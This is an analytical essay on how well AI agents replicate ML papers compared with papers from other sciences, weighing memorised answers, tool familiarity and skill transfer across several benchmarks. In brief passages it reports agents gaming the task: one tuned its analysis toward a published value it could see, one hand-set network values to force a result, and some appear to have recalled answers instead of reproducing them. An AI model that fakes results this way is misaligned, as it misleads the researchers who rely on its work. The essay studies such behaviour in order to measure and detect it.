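Whether ML papers are easier for agents to replicate than other papers seems to depend on whether the agent has the original code. When it does, there is little sign that ML papers are easier. The best current agents can rerun the code for nearly all the papers in CORE-Bench, whatever the field. In a small experiment, Nadgir and colleagues gave the same people ML and social science papers, and the results suggested, if anything, that the ML papers were harder.

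When the agent has to write the code, ML papers are probably somewhat easier than AI-for-science papers, at least with Replica's mix of papers and tight limits. Much of this gap may come from ML experiments that are older and take less compute. Recent language-model papers may be as hard as many AI-for-science papers, and they are closer to the work of a current AI lab. For science that uses no ML, the evidence is too indirect to show whether agents would do better or worse than on equally difficult ML papers.

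Replica's method could provide a more direct test. It needs only a paper with a results figure that an agent can recreate on a computer, so it could include papers from economics or astrophysics. Researchers could pair each of these with an ML paper from about the same year that needs similar computing power and expert time. People would also have to score attempts from both fields on one scale, to check that the judge is equally strict with both.

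ML papers would be easy to find, since Falck and colleagues estimate that three large ML conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year. The supply of papers from other fields would probably limit the size of the test. If the scores of individual papers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the test would need about 250 papers per field for an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gap, or fewer if the pairs of papers were well matched.

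## How far familiarity with papers, languages and libraries explains the scores

Agents might do better on ML papers because they remember the published results (answer memory) or because they know ML's languages, libraries and conventions well (tool familiarity). Answer memory should help most with famous older papers in any field, because the training data probably describes them many times. Tool familiarity should help wherever the work uses common software, even if the paper is new. An agent would benefit mainly from answer memory when replicating a famous 2005 economics paper with Stata code, and mainly from tool familiarity when replicating an obscure new paper with PyTorch code.

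The log-odds model that separated skill from difficulty had a single term for familiarity. Splitting it into answer memory m and tool familiarity t gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s + m + t − d,

where s and d are still the agent's general skill and the paper's difficulty.

Memorized answers seem to add little to scores when a benchmark hides both the results and the identity of the paper, at least outside ML. Familiarity with the tools affects scores a lot for very rare programming languages, but its effect on replications in R or Stata is much less certain.

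### Guessing answers and recognizing papers

Ye and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the answers to ReplicationBench's astrophysics tasks by taking away their tools for running code and making them guess every answer. GPT-5 got 1.8% right, o3 got 8.3%, and the other five models got between 5.0% and 8.1%.

These rates of correct guesses are low, but the scores were low too. o3 averaged 16% when it could run code, so its rate of correct guesses was about half its score. GPT-5's rate was a tenth of its score. o3 may have been able to calculate the same answers it guessed, so half of its successes don't necessarily come from memory. Ye and colleagues also saw no evidence of guessing in their final runs. Memory doesn't explain the differences between models' scores either, since the models that guessed best had slightly lower scores on average.

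A model can guess a value correctly without remembering it, because the rest of the paper can narrow down the possible values. But letting the models reason before they answered changed their rates by at most 1.3 percentage points, so they probably didn't infer many of the answers from the rest of the paper.

In social science, Alizadeh and colleagues removed identifying details from the code and data of 54 papers and tested whether agents could name each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code got all four right for six papers and the title right for ten. It got the year right for 26, but that can be inferred from dates in a dataset. Codex got all four right for none, and answered "unknown" for the authors, journal and year of 50 papers. It nevertheless answered most of the benchmark's questions correctly, so agents can evidently do much of this work without knowing which paper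 it comes from.

A different test by the same researchers gives more reason for concern. They ran both agents on CORE-Bench's 28 social science papers, once with the titles and authors visible and once without:

| Agent | Questions right, names visible | Questions right, names removed | No answer, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 88.9% | 1.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 76.5% | 16.7% |

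Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents given the names can retrieve answers without reproducing the analysis. That may be right, especially for Claude Code, whose extra errors were mostly wrong answers, but most of Codex's drop came from unanswered questions. Removing names could have caused some of those failures by breaking file paths or deleting useful clues. Someone would need to run the anonymized code by hand to rule this out. An agent with internet access could also look up a paper rather than remember it.

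Some of the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench may depend on agents knowing which paper they are working on. Repeating the test on CORE-Bench's computer science papers would show whether names help more for those papers.

### Papers newer than the training data

A model can't have memorized a paper that appeared after its training data ends. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code scored 93.3% on papers from before its cutoff and 96.2% on later ones. Codex scored 62.9% on earlier papers and 62.5% on later ones. Codex's result is more informative because its scores were low enough that familiarity could have raised them noticeably on the older papers. The pattern was similar when papers were dated by preprint instead of journal publication.

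Kohler and colleagues made the same comparison for agents that had to write the analysis themselves. They used five papers published in the *Economic Journal* before August 2025 and five published afterwards. Grades were slightly higher for the later papers, but the difference was not significant.

Ten papers are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If papers' average grades had a standard deviation of one letter grade, the difference between the two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 grades. Economists also often circulate working papers for years before journal publication, so the training data may have included some of the later papers.

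Kohler and colleagues also checked whether agents had typed results into their code instead of calculating them. They argue that remembered results would be hard to use because agents must produce their numbers with working code. This guards against the simplest kind of cheating, but an agent could still use a remembered number as a target and try different analyses until one came close. In AutoMat, where agents could see the published value, one agent used it as a target in this way with an alloy dataset.

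These tests suggest that m is small in astrophysics and social science, but none of them covers ML. If agents remember ML papers much better than economics papers, answer memory could still give ML an advantage. Falck and colleagues included three papers from after the models' training cutoffs among their eight full-size tasks, but that is too few to compare with older papers.

### Remembered methods

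An agent with a low guessing rate may still remember the paper's method. When Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code, they also removed any benefit from remembering how to write it. Models have probably seen thousands of programs that use Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, so a model might be able to write Adam from memory in a minute without knowing the numbers behind a particular figure in the original paper. It would fail the guessing test but do well on the replication.

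Familiarity with papers matters for Replica, which includes a task from the Adam paper. Falck and colleagues accept that some of their papers and figures are in the models' training data. They argue that this isn't a problem because nobody recorded how the original researchers made each figure, so no model can have learned the process. Many of the original experiments also had very different limits on time and computing power. Falck and colleagues didn't test this argument by measuring how much the models remember.

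The argument works better for exact figures than for methods. Other people have published their own code many times for Adam, dropout and variational autoencoders, all standard ML techniques in Replica, and no rule can stop a model from drawing on what it has already learned. Remembering the published figure could also help. In the boosting task, for example, an agent that remembers ten U-shaped curves can detect a mistake if it gets straight lines.

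Agents may remember older methods better because programmers have had longer to write and share code for them, which could partly explain why Replica scores are lower for more recent papers. Familiarity can also lower scores. When o3 used a standard formula instead of the one in a paper on calibrating a radio receiver, it may have been relying on what it had seen most often. An agent that does this would score higher on papers that follow common practice than on papers that depart from it, even if people found both equally difficult.

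### Common and rare programming languages

Testing the effect of tool familiarity requires tasks that differ only in the software used. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated the same short programming tasks into nine languages. In each task, the model gets a description of a function and has to write code that passes a set of tests. The table shows the share of 227 hard tasks that two of the four models solved in seven of the languages. It also gives the number of public projects in each language on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a rough measure of how common the language is.

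| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

Both models did best in Python and failed almost completely in the two newest languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Popularity is a poor predictor of scores for the languages in between. On two easier sets of tasks, all four models did better in Julia than in R, although R has about twelve times as many projects. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that models can handle a less common language if it resembles a popular one, as Lua resembles Python.

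The gap between Python and R could matter for replication. For o3-mini, the gap is 0.69 in log-odds, which would lower an agent's success rate from 60% to 43%, nearly as low as the 40% in the earlier example of a gap between fields.

The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the models tested were old, had only one attempt at each answer and couldn't run their code. A replication agent can read an error message and try again. Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, which error messages identify, but in R and Julia syntax errors were typically less than a tenth of failures.

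Short functions leave out most of what a replication involves, such as preparing data and choosing a statistical model. The study also doesn't cover Stata or Fortran. Quantum ESPRESSO, the materials package, is written mostly in Fortran, but an agent that uses it mainly writes input files. Familiarity with the file format and with sensible settings helps with this, and programming skill may not matter at all.

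### Running the original code or translating it

Nguyen and colleagues compared languages in actual replications by having the agent either run each study's code in its original language, often R, or translate it into Python first. The scores for running the analysis are out of 100. The last two columns show how well the agent's verdicts matched those of the human teams, measured by the F1 score averaged over the two possible verdicts and multiplied by 100.

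| Model | Running the analysis: original | Running the analysis: Python | Verdict: original | Verdict: Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 74 | 45 | 60 |
| o3 | 69 | 95 | 56 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 94 | 75 | 84 |

Translating the code helped all three models run the analysis, and their verdicts improved as well. This is weaker evidence for tool familiarity than it may seem, because a model that didn't understand R would have trouble translating it, and a bad translation would lead to wrong results. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to easier installation, since an agent that works only in Python doesn't have to set up another language and its packages.

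The verdicts are weaker evidence than the scores for running the analysis. With at most 39 studies, a ten-point difference is about four verdicts. GPT-5 scored 84 here but 77 in the main test, which also used Python. When it switched to Python, its score for interpreting the results fell from 91 to 78, even though its verdicts improved.

Evidence from social science also suggests that understanding code in a given language and getting it to run are different problems. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to work out each paper's research questions from its code and data, which depends more on understanding the code than on running it. Codex matched 85.3% of the questions for Python papers, its best result for any language, and 64.0% for Stata papers. Its low score for reproducing results in Python is therefore probably not due to a failure to understand the code, though very few of the papers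 use Python.

Codex produced no answer for 38.9% of Stata tasks, compared with 9.6% of R tasks. It may have seen too few Stata examples in training, but Stata code also had to be converted before it could be run. Either problem could explain the gap equally well, and both may contribute.

GPT-5's verdicts got worse when Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human team's code. Unfamiliarity with R is unlikely to explain this, because without that code GPT-5 had no R to read or translate. Gaps in the description of a method can cause errors in any programming language.

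### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several experiments could change one term of the model while keeping the others nearly constant:

| Experiment | Familiarity predicts | General skill predicts | Who has run a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same analysis in two languages | A higher score in the more common language | Similar scores | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Papers from before and after the end of the training data | Lower scores on the later papers | Similar scores if the papers are equally difficult | Alizadeh and colleagues; Kohler and colleagues |
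| The same paper with altered data | Lower scores, with some answers that fit the old data | Similar scores | Falck and colleagues, but only to compare agents |
| An unfamiliar library with its documentation | A large gap from a familiar library remains | The gap mostly closes | Giagnorio and colleagues, on unfamiliar languages |

One test would be to have an agent write the same analysis from the same description in both Python and R. The agent's skill, its memory of the answer and the paper's difficulty would be the same for both versions, so any gap in scores would come from the tools. The main complication is that correct code in two languages can give different answers. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a paper on training agents to test hypotheses, points out that Python's statistics packages often differ from R's in their default settings.

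Even a standard deviation can differ between languages. By default, Python's NumPy library divides by the number of observations n, while R divides by n − 1. With ten observations, R's answer is √(10/9) times NumPy's, or 5.4% higher. That is enough to turn an A into a B on Kohler and colleagues' scale. A fair test would need to specify such settings or have a separate answer key for each language.

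Comparing scores on older and newer papers can explain an advantage in ML only if the comparison includes both ML papers and papers from another field. If the advantage comes from remembering answers, it should shrink on papers that the model can't have seen. If it comes from familiarity with tools, it should remain as long as the new papers use the same libraries. The papers would also have to need similar amounts of computing power.

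Altering a paper's data can help show whether an agent is relying on memory. Suppose the invented bus study were a famous real paper, and someone changed its accident records so that the correct effect was −7.0% instead of the published −12.0%. An agent that still reported −12.0% would probably be relying on memory rather than the data. The analysis would be no harder than before, and running the original code on the altered data would produce the new answer key.

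Falck and colleagues built something similar for ten papers, five from ML and five from AI-for-science. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two new versions of a task from each paper, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim. For example, one version of the Adam task uses images of clothing instead of handwritten digits. Their agent Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 new versions, but this doesn't show whether either agent did worse on them than on the originals.

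A useful next step would be to compare the new versions that use different data with the originals. The versions with a different claim are not well suited to this comparison because they usually reverse the original finding, so an honestly run experiment might contradict the figure that the agent is supposed to recreate. Falck and colleagues haven't checked whether their judge grades these invented tasks as people would.

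To test whether an agent is remembering a paper's method, the researchers would have to change a step in the method, such as a formula, and see whether the agent follows the new text or the version it has seen before. Changing only the data wouldn't reveal this, because the remembered method would still work.

One way to make a library unfamiliar without making it harder to use is to rename all the functions in a common one, such as PyTorch, and supply documentation with the new names. An agent with good general skills should be able to read the documentation and do nearly as well as before, though perhaps more slowly. An agent whose performance depends on having seen thousands of PyTorch programs should do much worse.

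The results from rare languages fit the second prediction. Giagnorio and colleagues gave models relevant passages from the documentation of Gleam and MoonBit, which reduced syntax errors by only 9%. Five code examples reduced them by 15%. But these models couldn't test their code, so the results probably understate how much an agent that can do so could learn from documentation.

### Why tool familiarity still counts in ML

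Remembering a paper's results confounds measures of both general scientific skill and ML research capability, because new research has no published results to remember. Familiarity with languages and libraries confounds only the measure of general scientific skill. ML researchers work with ML code, so knowing PyTorch very well makes an agent better at ML research, even if that knowledge is useless for designing antennas.

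In the model's terms, ML research capability is s + t, where t is familiarity with ML's own tools. Mainly s could carry over to a field with different tools. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of ML papers and 40% of equally difficult papers from another field, and tests have ruled out that it remembered the answers. Tool familiarity would then account for the gap. The 60% would still fairly measure how well the agent replicates ML papers, but it would be a poor predictor of how the agent would do in the other field.

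Familiarity with public ML code may not fully carry over to an AI lab's own software either. Giagnorio and colleagues note that companies often develop programming languages that public models have hardly seen, and a lab's internal libraries could cause similar problems. A lab could train a model on its internal code, though. In Giagnorio and colleagues' tests, further training on the little Gleam and MoonBit code available raised success on hard tasks from about 1% to about 15%, and restoring the models' ability to follow instructions afterwards raised it above 25%.

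## Whether replication skill carries over between fields

If general skill accounts for much of an agent's success on ML papers, training an agent on ML papers should also make it better at replicating papers in other fields. The models that do best in one field should tend to do best in others, and agents should fail for similar reasons in each field. The evidence is strongest for the prediction about training, but that evidence covers only science papers that use ML.

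### Training an agent only on ML papers

Falck and colleagues built their agent, Faraday, from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday reads the paper, plans the experiments and interprets the results. Its instructions forbid it to write code, so it delegates all programming to a far larger model, GPT-5.5, running in Codex.

The researchers trained Faraday by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. They used only the 242 ML tasks in Replica, each of which asks for a missing figure from a paper. In the later stages, one step of training worked like this:

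1. Faraday attempts each of ten tasks eight times.
2. The judge scores each attempt three times, and the average is the attempt's reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with those of the other seven attempts at the same task.
4. The judge estimates how much each of Faraday's turns contributed to the result, so that important decisions count for more.
5. The software adjusts the model to make the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

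The comparison in step 3 is

aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other seven rewards) / 7,

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. An attempt that scores 0.7 when the others average 0.5 gets +0.2. Since the comparison stays within one task, Faraday gains nothing from being given an easy paper.

Training took 659 steps. If every step used ten tasks, Faraday went through the whole set about 27 times (659 × 10 / 242) and made more than 200 attempts at each task. This matters for the results, because the ML tasks in the main test are the same ones it had practised on:

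| Tasks | Number | Faraday's opponent | Faraday scored higher on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML papers used in training | 242 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 73% |
| AI-for-science papers | 68 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 60% |
| Altered versions of both kinds | 20 | GPT-5.5 | 95% |
| Full-size experiments | 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% |

In the first two rows, Faraday got credit for a task only if it beat both opponents on it. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of tasks, so 60% is a clear lead.

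The fall from 73% to 60% combines the effects of changing field and losing practice. Suppose Faraday would beat both opponents on 65% of ML tasks it had not trained on. Then 8 of the 13 points would come from the loss of practice and 5 from the change of field. If it would win on only 60% of those tasks, all 13 points would come from the loss of practice. Holding back some of the ML papers from training would have allowed the two effects to be measured separately.

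The fall could also be partly due to chance. Its 95% interval is about 0 to 26 points if the tasks are treated as independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because several tasks often come from one paper. The AI-for-science papers are harder, but that is less likely to explain the fall, since Faraday's opponents worked on the same papers.

### What Faraday learned

The clearest evidence of transfer is a comparison between Faraday, a Qwen model trained on ML papers, and the same model without that training. Both used the same scaffold and could call GPT-5.5, so they differed only in training. The untrained model was the weakest agent Falck and colleagues tested. Faraday had the highest average score on the AI-for-science papers too, 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

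Some of what Faraday learned looks like a general research habit. One ML task requires training a network to produce signals with precise timing. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding agent began setting the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. One chemistry task requires a model that can turn points in an abstract space back into molecules. GPT-5.5 working alone built a version that couldn't do this, so every molecule in its figure came from the dataset, while Faraday's version generated new ones. In both cases, Faraday ran the process that the figure was supposed to test. But the researchers chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday led by most, so they may be unusual.

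The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. This did not produce the same gain, and GPT-5.5 still scored well below Faraday.

However, less interesting skills would also carry over. Every Replica task has the same format, the same kind of GPU and the same judge. Faraday could have learned how to plan an hour of work, when to call its coding agent, and what sort of write-up this judge rewards. It never saw the rubrics, but the judge that scored it in the tests had also supplied its rewards in training. On the ML tasks, its lead over Claude came from more thorough experiments, better support for the paper's claim and figures that looked more like the paper's. It implemented the paper's method only about as faithfully as Claude did.

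Human rankings can't show whether people would prefer Faraday's attempt on a typical task, because people ranked attempts only on tasks where the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both Claude and GPT-5.5. On those tasks, they preferred Faraday's attempt to Claude's in 80% of rankings and to GPT-5.5's in 88%.

GPT-5.5 also supplied much of the scientific knowledge. Faraday could direct a chemistry experiment with little knowledge of chemistry, provided its coding agent had that knowledge. An earlier version of Faraday, trained with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as its coding agent, did better on the AI-for-science tasks as soon as the researchers switched the agent to GPT-5.5. Planning and supervision therefore seem to transfer between fields, but the result is weaker evidence about whether a single model could manage in a field where it had little knowledge.

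The altered tasks seem to give stronger evidence, because Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20. Half came from ML papers and half from AI-for-science papers, so Faraday won at least nine of the ten in each group. This hints that its lead holds outside ML. But nobody has checked the judge on invented tasks like these, and many of them reverse their source paper's real finding, so it's unclear what a high score means.

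The full-size experiments add little evidence because Faraday beat Claude on five of eight, with one attempt each. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five 36% of the time.

A better test of transfer would use papers in economics or antenna design, with a judge that was not used in training. Falck and colleagues suggest that training on a wider set of tasks might make an agent general enough to attempt benchmarks with a different format, such as PaperBench. Success on such a benchmark would make it much less likely that Faraday had mainly learned to do Replica tasks.

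### Whether the same models lead in different fields

If a general skill matters for replication, models should rank in a similar order on different benchmarks. Five models from 2025 were tested on both ReplicationBench, where Ye and colleagues had agents rebuild astrophysics results, and CORE-Bench Hard, where Kapoor and colleagues had them rerun released code with the CORE-Agent scaffold. In this table, 1 is the best rank, tied models share the average of their ranks, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

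| Model | ReplicationBench | CORE-Bench Hard | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 35.6% | 1.5 and 1 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 28.9% | 1.5 and 2 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 26.7% | 3 and 3.5 | 0.25 |
| o3 | 16% | 24.4% | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 14% | 26.7% | 5 and 3.5 | 2.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n models it is

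ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8,

or 0.79 with the usual correction for ties.

With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time (in 8 of the 120 possible orderings). One or two papers could also change the order on CORE-Bench Hard, where Sonnet 4, GPT-5, o4-mini and o3 solved 13, 12, 12 and 11 of the 45 papers.

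Other runs by Kapoor and colleagues show how fragile the result is:

| CORE-Bench runs used | Correlation with ReplicationBench |
|---|---|
| The five runs above | 0.79 |
| o4-mini at low instead of high reasoning | 0.97 |
| Both Claude models at high reasoning | 0.14 |
| A general-purpose scaffold (four models, without Sonnet 4) | −0.40 |

In the last row, GPT-5 falls from 26.7% to 11.1% and o4-mini rises to first place. Changing the scaffold or reasoning setting can therefore eliminate apparently strong agreement between fields.

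Even a reliable correlation might not reflect scientific skill. On ReplicationBench, ranking these models by score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they finished, so a model that keeps working could do well on both benchmarks without understanding either field better.

The comparison is also only indirectly about ML, since neither benchmark consists mainly of ML papers. *PaperBenchX*, which uses specialist simulators, would be better compared with RECLAIM, which uses recent ML papers, but no model has been tested on both.

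### One general score for many benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues ran the same nine models on several kinds of benchmark, which also allows a larger comparison. They ran three of the models at two reasoning settings, giving 12 sets of scores. The following correlations compare CORE-Bench Hard with three other tests, each in a scaffold designed for it. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data analysis tasks from published papers, SciCode has 65 problems in scientific programming, and SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 real software faults to fix.

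| Compared with CORE-Bench Hard | All 12 sets of scores | Claude and OpenAI models only |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.24 | −0.59 |
| SciCode | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.59 | 0.07 |

All the correlations in the first column are positive, as expected if replication is a general skill, but they depend on three models that did badly on most of the tests: DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without these models, the agreement disappears, and the order on ScienceAgentBench is partly the reverse of the order on CORE-Bench. OpenAI's o3 came first on ScienceAgentBench but tied for second-last on CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.1 came first on CORE-Bench but placed in the middle on ScienceAgentBench.

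Most scores in these calculations come from a single run, and random errors make any real correlation look smaller. The nine remaining scores on ScienceAgentBench all lie between 23% and 33%, so close that their order could be due to chance. Each benchmark also has its own scaffold, which may suit some models better than others, and the SciCode score for DeepSeek R1 is for a different version of the model. Strong models may still share a general skill, but the second column shows that such a skill can separate weak models from strong ones and still be of little use for predicting which strong model will do best in a new field.

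Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a single scale for many more models and tests. They give each model one capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predict scores with an S-shaped curve. In log-odds, this is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D),

where p is the model's expected score and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. It is close to the model used earlier to separate skill from difficulty, except that it has no term for familiarity with a field.

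A statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability score can describe overall progress well, because newer AI models tend to be better at nearly everything. For the same reason, a good fit is only limited evidence that skill transfers between fields. If developers improve ML and astrophysics through separate training in each, scores in the two fields will still rise together over time. Finding out whether an AI model is unusually good at ML requires checking whether it does better than the fitted curve predicts on several ML benchmarks and worse on several benchmarks from other fields.

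A shared ranking also doesn't show whether a model is equally good in both fields. Suppose three agents reproduce 70%, 60% and 50% of ML papers but only 30%, 20% and 10% of equally difficult antenna papers. The rank correlation is 1, yet every agent's success rate is 40 percentage points lower on antenna papers. One general factor could explain the agents' ranking even though all three are much better at ML.

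In *PaperBenchX*, the best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers, but 22 were fully reproduced by at least one of the ten agents. Weaker agents therefore reproduced at least nine papers that the best agent did not. If a single ability determined success, the best agent would succeed wherever another did. Luck could explain some of these cases, since an agent near the 90% threshold might pass on one attempt and fail on the next, but some may reflect real differences in what the agents are good at. Repeated attempts at those nine papers would help distinguish the two explanations.

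### Failures that recur across fields

Agents stop too early and check their work too little in both ML and other sciences. It is much harder to say whether they do so equally often, because benchmark makers count different things:

| Failure | Benchmark | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | RECLAIM (ML) | Average share of the GPU allowance used in failed attempts | 29% |
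| Stopping early | ReplicationBench (astrophysics) | Median run time as a share of the six-hour limit, by model | 1–11% |
| Weak checking | RECLAIM (ML) | Attempts that wrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 16% |
| Weak checking | REPRO-Bench (social science) | Wrongly approved papers where the agent skipped reading the code or comparing the results | 58% |

The two studies set their limits differently, which could explain why the astrophysics agents appear to give up sooner. Salunkhe and colleagues set each paper's allowance from an estimate of the computing power that the experiment needs. Ye and colleagues gave every attempt six hours, although a task such as counting stars needs only minutes. Their figure also includes successful attempts, so an agent that stopped early may have finished a short task rather than given up.

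The agents' logs are better evidence, since they show agents giving up too soon in both astrophysics (ReplicationBench) and ML (PaperBench and Replica). Agents also give up early outside research. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a test in which agents rebuild whole programs based on how those programs behave, and 97.4% of attempts ended before using half of the token allowance.

The two figures for weak checking are also hard to compare. RECLAIM's 16% is a share of all attempts at ML papers, while REPRO-Bench's 58% is a share of one kind of wrong verdict, where missing checks are likely to be common. RECLAIM's figure also includes only attempts with no check at all, while REPRO-Bench's includes agents that did one of the two checks.

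Definitions can differ this much even within one study. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search agents' logs for mistakes. The final answer broke an instruction in 63% of failed CORE-Bench runs, compared with 11% of failed SciCode runs. In CORE-Bench, that meant putting the wrong labels or types of data in a results file. In SciCode, it meant submitting something other than valid Python. The gap is probably due to the CORE-Bench rule being easier to break.

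Comparisons within each benchmark avoid some of this problem:

| Benchmark | Success rate after recovering from an error | Without such a recovery | Success rate with a check of the result | Without such a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 29% | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| SciCode | 48% | 31% | 50% | 27% |

(For SciCode, success here means solving at least one part of a problem.)

Agents that recovered from errors did better on both CORE-Bench and SciCode. Agents that checked their results also did better, though the difference was tiny on CORE-Bench, where a "check" only meant producing the required output files before writing the answer. On SciCode, the agent had to write and pass its own test. The figures don't prove that checking causes success, since an agent that is already doing well has more to check.

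If models fail for the same reasons in different fields, that would help explain why they rank similarly in each. Suppose an agent gives up on a quarter of the papers in both ML and astrophysics, and reproduces 60% of the ML papers and 40% of the astrophysics papers that it finishes working on. Its scores will be 45% and 30%. If its developers stop it from giving up, both scores rise by a third, to 60% and 40%. This improvement carries over fully between the fields, even though the agent has learned nothing about either subject and is still worse at astrophysics.

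In RECLAIM, the four most common mistakes were rarer in the two strongest agents than in the two weakest, but others were not. The stronger agents got partway through many more papers, but their rate of matching the final number improved much less. On papers without trained weights, the share of attempts that reached at least a partial result ranged from 27% for the weakest agent to about 70% for the best, while the share that fully reproduced the result ranged only from 15% to 27%.

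Researchers could test how much of the shared ranking comes from persistence by running several models on both ML and astrophysics papers, with and without a scaffold like the one from Starace and colleagues that keeps an agent working until its time runs out. If the models' scores moved closer together in both fields when none of them could stop early, persistence would account for part of the shared ranking. Any remaining difference between the fields would have to come from something else, such as the difficulty of the papers or the models' familiarity with the tools.
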